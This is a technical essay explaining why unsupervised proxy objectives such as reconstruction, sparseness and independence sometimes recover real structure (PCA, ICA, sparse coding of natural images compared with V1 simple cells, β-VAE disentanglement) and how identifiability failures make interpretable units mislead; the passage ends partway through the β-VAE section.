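# Why proxy objectives sometimes recover meaningful structure, and when that success misleads

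## What a proxy objective is and what it means for it to recover structure

Unsupervised learning is machine learning on unlabelled data. A researcher has a collection of images, documents or brain recordings and wants to know what kinds of thing it contains, or which few causes explain its variety. No formula measures success at this, so the researcher has a program minimise a number that a computer can evaluate, such as the error in rebuilding the data from a short summary, and hopes that doing so will also produce the description they want. This often works. Such methods have produced image filters that resemble cells in the visual cortex, and directions inside language models that line up with recognisable concepts. But they sometimes produce descriptions that are just as readable but wrong.

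A supermarket's managers want to know why customers come in, but they have only till receipts. An analyst writes a program that sorts the receipts into ten piles, minimising the average difference between a receipt and the rest of its pile. That average is the *proxy objective*, a quantity that a method optimises because it is easy to compute and that stands in for the structure the user wants. Each pile is a *unit*, one element of a learned description that people read separately. In other methods a unit is a neuron, a coordinate, a direction or a topic. The reason for a trip, such as a party or a new baby, is a *factor*, a variable in the process that generated the data. The analyst's decisions to ask for ten piles and to count all brands of nappy as one item are *inductive biases*. An inductive bias is anything in the model, training procedure or data preparation that favours one solution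 over others that fit equally well.

Suppose one pile is full of nappies and formula milk, and the analyst labels it "new parents". The program had no data on anyone's family. It may still have recovered a factor, but the analyst can't tell that from the contents of the pile.

### Why a good fit leaves the units open

An autoencoder is a pair of functions. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into a photograph. The possible lists make up the *latent space*, and each number in the list is a latent coordinate. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the difference between the original photograph and the decoder's output.

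Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, use faces to show how little this fixes. Let three factors generate the photographs: azimuth *a* (the direction in which the head points), skin brightness *s* and hair length *h*. The ideal code is simply (*a*, *s*, *h*). Now replace it with

z₁ = 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h
z₂ = 0.25a + 0.75s − 0.61h
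z₃ = −0.61a + 0.61s + 0.50h

Up to rounding, this is a rotation of the latent space by 60 degrees about a line midway between the azimuth and brightness axes. Lengthening the hair by one unit, with nothing else changed, moves the three coordinates by 0.61, −0.61 and 0.50. Turning the head also moves all three, so z₁ has no sensible name. Yet the new code holds exactly the same information as the old one, because a decoder can recover hair length as 0.61z₁ − 0.61z₂ + 0.50z₃, and the other two factors in the same way.

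The argument needs neither faces nor three dimensions. Call the encoder E, the decoder D and the rotation U. Rotate the code after encoding, and undo the rotation before decoding, which for a rotation means multiplying by the transpose Uᵀ. The output is then D(UᵀU E(x)) = D(E(x)). The error is the same for every photograph, so a low error can never be evidence for one orientation of the axes over another. (Stretching the latent space does no harm either, provided the decoder undoes it.)

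When a method trained on reconstruction returns coordinates that people can interpret, something besides reconstruction determined them, and the designers may not have intended it. The variational autoencoder is a version that adds random noise to the code. Rolínek and colleagues trace its interpretable coordinates to a simplification in the formula for that noise, and they assume that its designers simplified the formula for convenience.

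### Two classical ways to choose the axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from the data, then finds the direction of greatest variance, the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, derives these directions as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix XXᵀ/n, where X has a row for each kind of measurement and a column for each of n samples. In his example, three arbitrarily placed cameras film a ball on a spring moving back and forth along one line, which gives six numbers at each moment. PCA finds that most of the variation lies along a single direction, the line of the spring. The leading components also reconstruct the data with the smallest squared error of any linear summary of their size. But a linear autoencoder that minimises the same error has many other solutions,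 as Rolínek and colleagues point out, because the components can be rotated or stretched without increasing the error. Requiring the axes to be at right angles and ranked by variance singles out PCA's axes, unless two directions have equal variance.

Independent component analysis (ICA) optimises statistical independence, whereas PCA optimises variance. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) explains ICA with a party at which two microphones record one voice and some music. Sound adds linearly, so the recordings are x = As, where s holds the two sources and the unknown matrix A holds weights that depend on how near each source is to each microphone. ICA first *whitens* the recordings by applying PCA and rescaling every direction to variance one. This removes all correlation and leaves only a rotation unknown. The algorithm then searches for the rotation that makes the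 outputs as close to independent as possible. Two sources are independent when their joint probability factorises, p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁)p(s₂). PCA alone misses the directions that belong to the voice and the music because, in a plot of one recording against the other, they need not be perpendicular and neither need be the direction of largest variance.

### The Gaussian ambiguity

ICA's search for the last rotation can succeed only if the rotation leaves some trace in the data. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian variables (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is

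p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

Only s₁² + s₂² enters the formula. That is the squared distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of the pair is a round cloud. Now turn the axes by any angle θ:

t₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ
t₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Since t₁² + t₂² = s₁² + s₂², the new pair has the same density as the old, so t₁ and t₂ are also independent Gaussians. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) use this symmetry in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* to prove that no method can recover Gaussian sources from their mixtures. The pair s mixed by A and the pair t mixed by a suitably rotated A give recordings with identical probabilities, so even more data would not distinguish them.

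ICA still returns an answer when the data contain several Gaussian components, but according to *How Many Separable Sources?* (2015), random fluctuations in the sample determine which "sources" it returns. PCA returns independent components for any Gaussian data, but these are not the true sources if the true sources are not at right angles. Shlens remarks that PCA is sufficient for Gaussian data, and it does find the sources in his drawing, where they are at right angles and have unequal variances.

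The proof also assumes that each observation is an independent draw. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, notes that even Gaussian sources can sometimes be separated by using the order of observations in time, provided each source correlates with its own past in a different way.

Non-Gaussian sources break the symmetry. Hyvärinen gives a toy dataset of four equally likely points: (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The two coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, since the second must be 0 whenever the first is −1. Rotating the points by 45 degrees moves them to (±0.71, ±0.71), with every combination of signs equally likely, so the coordinates become independent. PCA cannot single out this angle, because the correlation is zero and the variance is the same at every angle. The coordinates are independent only at 45 degrees and at quarter turns from it.

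Many ICA algorithms look for the least Gaussian outputs, because mixing makes signals more Gaussian. In the example, a coin toss has two values, while each coordinate of the unturned picture, a mixture of two tosses, is zero half the time and ±1 otherwise, which is already a little closer to a bell curve. ICA can recover the sources, up to their order, sign and scale, if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the mixing is linear and invertible. If the mixing is nonlinear, independence is no longer enough. This is closely related to the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, which belongs with the discussion of β-VAE.

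### Identifiability, and how a stable answer can be wrong

Statisticians call a solution *identifiable* when the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely, up to stated harmless changes such as reordering. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) introduce the idea with an imagined renderer that draws each image from a list of inputs, such as "car", "red" and a position. They ask when someone who has only the images can work back to the inputs. A colour gives the same image whether it is written as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and value, so the two descriptions count as equivalent.

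Whether a transformation of the code is harmless depends on how the code is used. A rotation does little harm if the whole code goes into a classifier that can learn to undo it. But a rotation mixes the units, so for someone who interprets them one at a time, only reordering, rescaling and changes of sign are safe. A proof of identifiability "up to rotation" therefore doesn't justify naming individual coordinates.

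*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that earlier work conflated. *Statistical identifiability* means that repeated training runs give the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Formally, for any two minimisers f and f′ of the objective, some allowed transformation h satisfies ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance. *Structural identifiability* means that the representation matches the true factors of the generating process, up to a simple transformation. Formally, for every minimiser f, some allowed h satisfies ‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε, where u denotes the true factors. If every run matches the truth, the runs must match each other, but they can match each other without matching the truth.

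Nelson and colleagues also measured the statistical kind, using pairs of networks with the same design and data but trained separately. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the best one-to-one matching of coordinates left an average error of 0.382, as a fraction of the latent space's diameter. Allowing a rotation and a change of scale reduced the error to 0.206. ICA, with no supervision, closed about 40 per cent of that gap. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the corresponding errors were 0.219 and 0.150, and ICA closed a quarter of the gap. In both pairs, the spaces matched more closely than the individual units did, but these errors don't measure whether the units are true.

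PCA gives the same result every time it is run on the same data, even when that result doesn't reflect the data's structure. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, draw three datasets with identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. The components capture all the structure in the single cloud. But the dinosaur is one long curved line, and the two straight axes correspond to nothing in it.

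PCA can also produce structure that the data lack. Dyer and Kording discuss work by Shinn in which smooth signals, shifted in time, give components that oscillate although the signals don't. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) has a toy case that makes the mechanism plain. Every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped bump z(t), scaled by its own strength aᵢ. If the bumps coincide, all responses are multiples of one curve and PCA returns one component. But experimenters often pool neurons from different sessions, so each bump arrives with a small shift τᵢ, and the response is

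aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t).

The expansion includes a second curve, the slope z′. A bump's slope is positive and then negative, so its plot is a wave, and the next term adds another wave. Repeating the experiment will produce the waves again.

### Four ways a readable unit can mislead

*Coincidental interpretability* is the general name for such failures. A unit looks meaningful for a reason other than the one claimed, so the interpretation stops holding when the data, settings or test change. This has at least four sources, and several can affect the same result.

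In *accidental alignment*, the axes that the objective favours match the factors only in a particular dataset. Suppose a set of face photographs varies most in azimuth, less in brightness and least in hair length, and these factors vary independently and change the picture in perpendicular directions. PCA then returns three easily named components, one for each factor. But if azimuth and brightness account for equal variance in a new set of photographs, every pair of perpendicular axes in their plane satisfies PCA equally well. PCA no longer favours the pair that matches azimuth and brightness, even though faces themselves haven't changed.

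A *built-in result* is one that the modeller's choices already contained. Shlens considers a person riding a Ferris wheel. The angle of the wheel is enough to describe the rider's position, but PCA on the raw coordinates fails to find it. PCA does find the angle if the analyst first converts the positions to polar coordinates. The angle is correct, but an analyst who chose polar coordinates had already guessed that there was a wheel, so the output adds little evidence for one. The supermarket's "new parents" pile is also built in to a small extent if the analyst had merged nappies and formula into a category called "baby".

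Sometimes the check is too easy to pass. An *undemanding test* is a label or score that a null model would also pass. A *null model* is a comparison system or dataset built to lack the claimed structure and analyzed in the same way. If the supermarket's items were shuffled at random among the receipts, the program would still make ten piles, and a willing reader could name some of them. Hyvärinen complains that scientists often report independent components with no validation, and describes a null for them. The test is to run ICA on separate datasets and see whether the resulting components are more similar than completely random rotations after whitening would make them. A component that beats this null is probably not noise, but the test establishes only the statistical property, that the component repeats, and not the structural one.

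*Inherited structure* arises when the object of study is a network rather than the data. Suppose the supermarket trains a neural network to forecast sales from receipts. To learn how the network works, an analyst sorts its activations (the numbers its neurons produce) into piles, and one pile again consists of new parents. That grouping may be real but come from similarities among the receipts. Similar receipts tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, including an untrained one with random weights. If the untrained network yields the same pile, the pile is not evidence of anything the forecaster learned.

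## Sparse coding of natural images and the filters of the visual cortex

Signals from a mammal's eyes first reach the cortex in the primary visual cortex, or V1. Many neurons there are *simple cells*, which behave roughly like linear filters. Light in one small part of the visual field excites or inhibits a simple cell depending on where it falls, and the map of these effects is the cell's *receptive field*. The field typically consists of a few parallel stripes, alternately excitatory and inhibitory, so the cell fires most for an edge or bar of a particular position, angle and thickness. Neuroscientists describe such fields as localised, oriented and bandpass.

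One explanation is that these filters suit the statistics of natural scenes. Olshausen and Field supported this explanation in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), where a program learned similar filters from photographs, without any data on neurons. The program's proxy objective combined reconstruction error with *sparseness*, meaning that only a few units are active for any image. Sparse autoencoders, now applied to language models, rest on the same idea. The result could be evidence about images, the brain, or both.

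### The cost function

The program treats a small image patch I(x, y) as a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The patterns φᵢ, or *basis functions*, are the same for every patch, while the coefficients aᵢ change from patch to patch. Training looks for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the outer sum in the first term runs over pixels. That term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term charges a penalty S for the activity of each unit, with σ setting the scale of the coefficients and λ the weight of sparseness against accuracy.

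Reconstruction error leaves the axes free to rotate, as in an autoencoder, so the penalty has to fix them. Take two coefficients whose squares add up to 1. With S(x) = log(1 + x²), the total penalty is log 2 = 0.69 for the activity (1, 0) and 2 log 1.5 = 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71), so it is lower when everything is loaded onto one unit. Olshausen and Field also tried |x|, which gives 1 and 1.41, and −exp(−x²), which gives −1.37 and −1.21, and all three penalties produced similar results. A penalty of x² would have failed because it gives exactly 1 for both activities. In probabilistic terms, it corresponds to assuming Gaussian coefficients, which brings back the Gaussian ambiguity. The penalty log(1 + x²) corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

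The axes the program finds also depend on the photographs, because the total penalty over many patches is low only if a few patterns are enough to represent each patch.

Training alternates between two steps. In the inference step the patterns stay fixed, and the program finds the best coefficients for each patch by letting them settle under

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ).

Here bᵢ measures how well pattern i matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ measures the overlap between patterns i and j, so units with overlapping patterns compete to represent the same part of the image. The last term shrinks small coefficients proportionally more than large ones. For S(x) = log(1 + x²), the slope S′(x) is 0.20 at x = 0.1, which is twice x, and 0.60 at x = 3, which is a fifth of x.

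In the learning step the coefficients stay fixed and each pattern changes by

Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩,

where Î is the reconstruction, η is a small learning rate and the brackets denote an average over patches. A unit that was active when the program left something unexplained absorbs some of the remainder. There is one loophole. Halving all the coefficients and doubling all the patterns would leave the reconstruction unchanged and reduce the penalty. Olshausen and Field closed it by rescaling the patterns during training to keep the variance of every coefficient equal.

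### What the program learned

The training data were 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The coarse components of such scenes account for most of the variance and would dominate the squared error, so a filter first boosted the finer components (an approximate whitening) and removed the very finest. The program started with 192 random patterns and updated them after every 100 patches. The patterns stopped changing after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

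Nearly all the patterns became small striped patches, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. The reconstruction error was 10 per cent of the image variance. The learned filters had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (about a 2.1-fold range of stripe frequencies), against about 1.5 octaves (2.8-fold) for measured simple cells. Their average ratio of length to width was 1.3, against about 2 in the cortex. Olshausen and Field call these figures "reasonably similar", which seems fair given that the program used no neural data, although the learned filters are clearly stubbier than the real ones.

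The coefficients also became sparser. Their kurtosis, a measure of how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is, rose from 7.0 with the initial random patterns to 20 after learning. But the inference step suppresses small coefficients whatever the patterns are, so sparse activity alone would have been a weak test.

One of two controls on what the filters mean used artificial images built from known parts. The parts were single pixels in one dataset, gratings spanning the whole image in another, and overlapping striped patches in a third. They were active independently and sparsely, and the program recovered them from a random start in every dataset. So the objective doesn't build in the striped shape, because it returns pixels or gratings when those are the parts. But the test was favourable, since the images were sums of sparse parts, exactly as the model assumes.

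The other control was a null model for PCA. Olshausen and Field recomputed the principal components for images with the same amount of energy at each frequency as natural images but with scrambled phases, which destroys edges and leaves textured noise. The leading components looked identical to those of natural patches, so their orientation, which could be mistaken for crude edge detection, came from the spectrum alone.

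The paper does not report a matching run of sparse coding on the scrambled images, but theory suggests that it would not produce localised filters, which depend on structure that scrambling removes. Phase-scrambled images are close to Gaussian, so after whitening the Gaussian ambiguity applies and no set of axes should give sparser coefficients than another.

### Other objectives that give the same filters

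Olshausen and Field conclude that preserving information and being sparse are "sufficient" to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. Sufficiency alone does not show that the brain optimises sparseness, because many alternative objectives also account for these properties.

In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues trained five algorithms on the same ten photographs: ICA, sparse coding, a sparse autoencoder, a restricted Boltzmann machine (a probabilistic neural network) and k-means, which sorts patches into clusters. All five learned localised, bandpass filters that broadly matched macaque data, and none was clearly better than the rest. The researchers had tuned each algorithm to fit the biological measurements, training about 60,000 models in all, so the match partly results from this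 search. As a check, they tuned the settings for one sense and tested them on others, using recordings of sound and of the pressure on a grasping hand. The fit was slightly worse, but the pattern of successes and failures was the same.

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explain why such different methods agree. In Hebbian learning a connection strengthens when the input and the receiving neuron are active together. The nonlinear version is

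Δw ∝ x f(wᵀx),

where x is the input, w holds the neuron's connection weights and f is some curve. Sparse coding with a single unit reduces to this rule. The unit's response is y = g(wᵀx), where the penalty S determines g, and reducing the reconstruction error changes the weights by xy − wy². The second part only rescales the weights, so the shape of the filter depends on x g(wᵀx). ICA has the same form, except that the curve comes from the learning rule instead of the neuron's response.

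The rule moves the weights w towards a maximum of the average of F(wᵀx), where F is the integral of f. On whitened images, wᵀx has the same variance for every w of a given length, so only the shape of its distribution can affect this average. If f(u) = u³, then F(u) = u⁴/4, which averages 0.75 for a Gaussian variable of variance one and 1.5 for a Laplacian variable of the same variance, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The rule therefore finds directions in which wᵀx has long tails. In photographs, these directions are small edge filters, whose output is close to zero on most patches and large on a few.

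Many other curves rank the filters in the same order. Brito and Gerstner tried ten, and seven produced localised, oriented filters, including the curves from three versions of sparse coding, one from ICA and one from a model of real synapses. The other three did not: a straight line, which responds only to variance, and two symmetric curves. Reversing the sign of any of the seven gave random-looking patterns, because the rule then selected for the *shortest* tails. By their analysis, roughly half of all possible curves should work.

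These methods could all be said to reward sparseness in one sense, because a unit with a long-tailed response is quiet for most images. But they don't require that few neurons be active at once, which is the usual claim about the brain. A single neuron trained this way learns an edge filter, with no other neurons involved and no limit on how often it fires.

The preparation of the images turned out to matter more than the choice of curve. When Brito and Gerstner replaced exact whitening with the approximate filter from the 1996 study, small networks learned patterns spread across the whole patch, similar to principal components. The leftover correlations outweighed the long tails. Only with 1,000 competing neurons did smaller filters appear, as competition pushed units away from the patterns that their neighbours had already taken. Whitening is thus an inductive bias in its own right, and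 one that is easy to overlook because it happens before learning starts. (The requirement isn't absolute: Brito and Gerstner (2024), in *Learning what matters*, derive a learning rule that cancels the effect of such correlations by itself.)

Localised filters also appear when the objective has no sparseness term. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, point to AlexNet, which was trained to classify photographs and has localised filters in its first layer. To find a mechanism, they studied a much simpler task, in which a network receives a row of numbers and has to tell whether the correlations between them extend over a short or a long distance. They derived an equation with two parts for a single neuron early in training. One part limits the overall size of the weights. The other passes each position's weight, smoothed over its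 neighbours, through a curve whose shape depends on how the individual inputs are distributed. If the curve bends upwards, weights that start slightly larger grow faster than the rest, and the weights become concentrated in one small region.

The curve bends upwards when the inputs have sufficiently negative excess kurtosis, meaning shorter tails than a Gaussian. Inputs that are always +1 or −1 are the extreme case. In 26 of 28 training runs on such inputs, the equation predicted the exact position of the bump. With sufficiently positive excess kurtosis, the weights became waves across the whole input. Yet ICA learned localised filters on data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where the theory predicts that the network would learn none. Changing the data could therefore distinguish the two explanations. The model shows that localisation alone is a poor sign of sparseness. However, its filters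 have no preferred orientation, so it is still far from V1 and does not explain the full shape of simple cells' filters.

### Do the details of the cells separate the theories?

Even if every objective produces edge filters, one objective's mixture of filter shapes might match the cortex better than the others'. Ringach (2002) made this comparison in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, using 70 simple cells from macaques. He fitted each receptive field with a Gabor function, a striped wave that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope, and measured the envelope's width and length in units of the distance between stripes. Both measures are small for a round blob and large for a field with many long stripes.

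ICA and sparse coding both produced filters with more stripes than the cells' receptive fields had, and neither produced many of the blob-like fields that are common in the monkey. Ringach thought it was premature to reject the underlying principles over these mismatches, because the predicted shapes depend on the choice of images, preprocessing and algorithm, and nobody had explored those choices thoroughly.

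Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, confirmed the mismatch for the 1996 model and changed the penalty. Their version counts the active units, however weak their activity, so the penalty is 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (0.71, 0.71). With three times as many units as inputs, the new model learned blobs, edge detectors and many-striped fields in proportions close to the macaque's. Because they chose the weight of the penalty to fit the biological data, this match is not a prediction. They tuned the older model in the same way, so tuning doesn't explain why the new one did better.

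Other changes to the model also produce the missing shapes. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, obtained the same three classes of field from 1,536 spiking units, six times the number of pixels. Each connection changed using only information available at that connection, which makes the model more biologically plausible. They also cite earlier work in which the ordinary |x| penalty gave a similar variety of fields once there were four times as many units as pixels, though that work made no quantitative comparison with cells. If that result holds up, a larger network can produce some of the variety that Rehn and Sommer attributed to the new penalty.

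Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, questioned the assumption that the components of an image add together. When one branch crosses another, the nearer one hides the farther one, so their brightnesses don't add. The study compared a linear model with an otherwise identical one in which only the strongest component counts at each pixel. The occlusion model learned many more blob-like fields, and did so in every control, although changing the preprocessing altered the proportions in both models.

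So the blobs could be evidence for counting active units, for a large population or for occlusion. The finer comparison exposed a real failure in the early models, but each repair fits the same data, so the fit again can't show which explanation is right. Brito and Gerstner add that network size and preprocessing may affect the variety of shapes more than the learning model does.

### What the filters are evidence for

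An example with invented numbers shows how these rivals weaken the case for sparseness. Suppose a neuroscientist considers five possible objectives for V1 equally likely, at 20 per cent each. Four of them, including sparseness, would each produce oriented filters with probability 0.9. The fifth, maximising variance, would do so with probability 0.05. After she finds oriented filters in the cortex, the probability of variance maximisation drops to about 1 per cent, but that of sparseness rises only to about 25 per cent. The filters are strong evidence against variance maximisation, but they don't favour sparseness over the other three objectives. The list may also be incomplete, since V1 could have acquired its filters as a by-product of learning some other task, as AlexNet did.

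Experiments on animals raised with abnormal vision are a stricter test of the models, because a model has to reproduce how the cells change when the input changes. Kittens that wear goggles restricting what they see to a single orientation develop a V1 with far too many cells tuned to it. When Saxe and colleagues filtered photographs in a similar way, all five of their algorithms developed the same excess. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) tested three sparse coding models on six kinds of abnormal rearing, and all three matched the observed changes about equally well. These results are good evidence that early experience shapes the filters through the statistics of what the animal sees, but they don't distinguish between the models' objectives.

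Evidence that could do so has to come from something other than the shape of the filters. Recordings of activity are the most direct test of sparseness, but Zylberberg and colleagues describe reports of sparse activity, of dense activity and of both together, with no agreed standard for how sparse a sparse cortex should be. Interactions between neurons could also provide evidence. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) predicts particular departures from linear responses when units outnumber the dimensions of the input, because overlapping units compete. This competition works by subtraction in the 1996 model and by multiplication and a threshold in Rehn and Sommer's model, so recordings from neural circuits could in principle distinguish the two models.

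If only one penalty produced edge filters from the photographs, the filters might be an artefact of that penalty. Because many unrelated rules produce them, and reversing the sign of those rules eliminates them, the explanation must lie largely in the whitened images. The rules find directions in these images along which the value is usually near zero and occasionally large.

That structure is real, but the program recovered more from the artificial images, where the patterns it found were the actual parts. Real scenes contain objects that hide one another, and a linear sum of stripes describes them poorly. Brito and Gerstner cite studies in which sparse coding and ICA models generated poor imitations of natural image patches, and sometimes scored only marginally better than simpler models on the quantities they optimise. An edge filter responds in the same way to a branch, a shadow or the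 horizon because it detects a regularity that all three produce, and the code has no unit for any of them.

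## β-VAE and the separation of image factors

Edge filters describe small patches of an image. A more ambitious goal is a code for the whole image in which one number gives an object's position, another its colour and a third its size. Researchers call such a code *disentangled*, because changing one factor in the scene changes only one latent coordinate. In the late 2010s, the leading unsupervised methods for learning such codes were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), the autoencoder that adds noise to its code. The best known is the β-VAE, introduced by Higgins and colleagues in 2017. When it is trained on photographs of faces, changing one coordinate turns the head and changes little else.

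### The loss and its blindness to rotation

For an image x, a VAE's encoder outputs not a single point but a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each latent coordinate. The program draws zⱼ from the Gaussian with that mean and variance, and the decoder D has to rebuild the image from the noisy result. Training minimises

L = E‖D(z) − x‖² + (β/2) Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

The first term is the reconstruction error, averaged over the noise. The second is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the Gaussian for this image lies from the *prior*, a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. A coordinate that doesn't depend on the image, with μ = 0 and σ² = 1, contributes zero to the divergence. One with μ = 2 and σ² = 0.01 contributes ½(4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) = 3.81. The second term therefore penalizes precision, and β sets the size of the penalty.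 An ordinary VAE has β = 1, while a β-VAE uses a larger value, such as 4.

The β-VAE's prior is a standard Gaussian, which is round and so has no preferred axes. As in a plain autoencoder, the decoder can undo any rotation of the code. If the encoder could output a Gaussian cloud of any shape, rotating the clouds wouldn't change their divergence from the prior either. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the ideal objective therefore takes the same value for every rotation of the code. This undermines a common explanation for the β-VAE's success, which was that the prior should push the code towards independent factors because it treats the coordinates as independent.

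The formula above differs slightly from this ideal. Its encoder outputs one variance per coordinate and no correlations, so its clouds can stretch only along the axes. Rotating a cloud with variances 0.01 and 1 by 45 degrees gives both coordinates a variance of 0.505 and a correlation of 0.98 or −0.98, depending on the direction. This encoder cannot represent the rotated cloud.

### The impossibility theorem

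Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no objective can recover the factors from every collection of images. If z is a list of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor almost everywhere.

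The proof builds f by warping the factors, rotating them and reversing the warp. Take two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. The warp replaces each value with the point at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian, so (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0). The factors are now independent standard Gaussians, so a rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees clockwise gives (0.91, −0.91), and converting back to percentiles gives (0.82, 0.18). The same steps leave (0.5, 0.5) unchanged. Changing only the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore changes both new coordinates.

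A second renderer could take the new coordinates, convert them back to the old ones and draw the picture. It would produce the same images as the first renderer, with the same probabilities. A method given only the images therefore returns the same code for both renderers, and a code that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. Linear ICA avoids this problem for non-Gaussian sources only because it assumes linear mixing, which rules out the warp.

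The theorem covers arbitrary renderers, so a method may still work on the images people actually have. According to Locatello and colleagues, this requires two inductive biases. The method must favor some solutions over others, and the data must be structured so that those solutions are correct.

### A study of 12,000 models

The same researchers then tested how well the existing methods work in practice. They trained six versions of the VAE at six regularisation strengths each, with 50 random seeds, on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had the same network design and ten latent coordinates. Four of the datasets were variants of dSprites, which shows small flat shapes that vary in position, size and rotation. Another, Shapes3D, shows a single object in a room with coloured walls and floor. The true factor values are known for all seven datasets, so the researchers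 could score each code against them.

One of the six scores was the *mutual information gap* (MIG). For each factor, the gap is the difference between the amounts of information that the two most informative latent coordinates carry about it, divided by the factor's entropy, which is the most information any coordinate could carry about it. The MIG is the average gap over all factors. It is 1 if each factor is determined by one coordinate and the others carry no information about it, and 0 if the top two coordinates tie for every factor.

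On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. No method was consistently best, and a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

This matters more because the study found no way to recognise the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, KL divergence and the full training loss had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Settings that worked on one dataset also only weakly predicted what would work on another. The researchers picked the best setting by a given score and compared it with a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to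 54.9 per cent when both the dataset and the score were different.

Most of the penalties act on the noisy samples z, whereas users normally take the means μ as the code. Stronger regularisation generally made the samples less correlated but the means more correlated, except in a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

A higher disentanglement score also did not reliably help a classifier learn the factors from fewer examples. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the work to more than 14,000 models and found that the scores differ systematically in the notion of disentanglement they measure. The same team's *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) mentions a newer proposal to select models by their stability. That could help if the good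 solutions are the ones that recur, but recurrence is a statistical property that a wrong solution can also have.

### How a shortcut in the noise picks the axes

Some runs in the study do separate the factors well, far more often than random rotations would, even though the ideal objective scores all rotations equally. Rolínek and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's noise being uncorrelated, which means that its covariance matrix is diagonal (all entries off the diagonal are zero).

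During training, a VAE's coordinates soon split into two groups. Some become noise, and the decoder ignores them. The others stay active, with variances σ² far below 1. For an active coordinate, σ² is negligible next to −log σ², so the KL divergence is roughly ½(μ² − log σ² − 1). This approximation was accurate to within 3 per cent for at least 90 per cent of training on all five datasets tested.

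Which rotation of the code gives the smallest reconstruction error for a fixed total divergence? Rotation doesn't change the sum of the μ² terms, so fixing the divergence also fixes the remaining sum of −log σ² terms, and therefore the product of the variances. The model can then make one coordinate more precise only by making others less precise.

The noise damages the picture by an amount that depends on the decoder's Jacobian J. This is a matrix whose column cⱼ records how the pixels change when coordinate j moves slightly. A small noise vector ε changes the picture by about Jε. Because the noise in different coordinates is uncorrelated, the cross terms average to zero and the expected squared damage is

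E‖Jε‖² = Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ².

Suppose two factors change the image in perpendicular directions, with scales 3 and 1, and the product of the noise variances is 1. (In a real model the product is much smaller, which shrinks all the damage values below by the same proportion.) If the latent axes match the factors, the damage is 9σ₁² + σ₂². It is lowest when the two terms are equal, at σ₁² = 1/3 and σ₂² = 3, where it is 2√(9·1) = 6. The coordinate that changes the image more therefore gets less noise.

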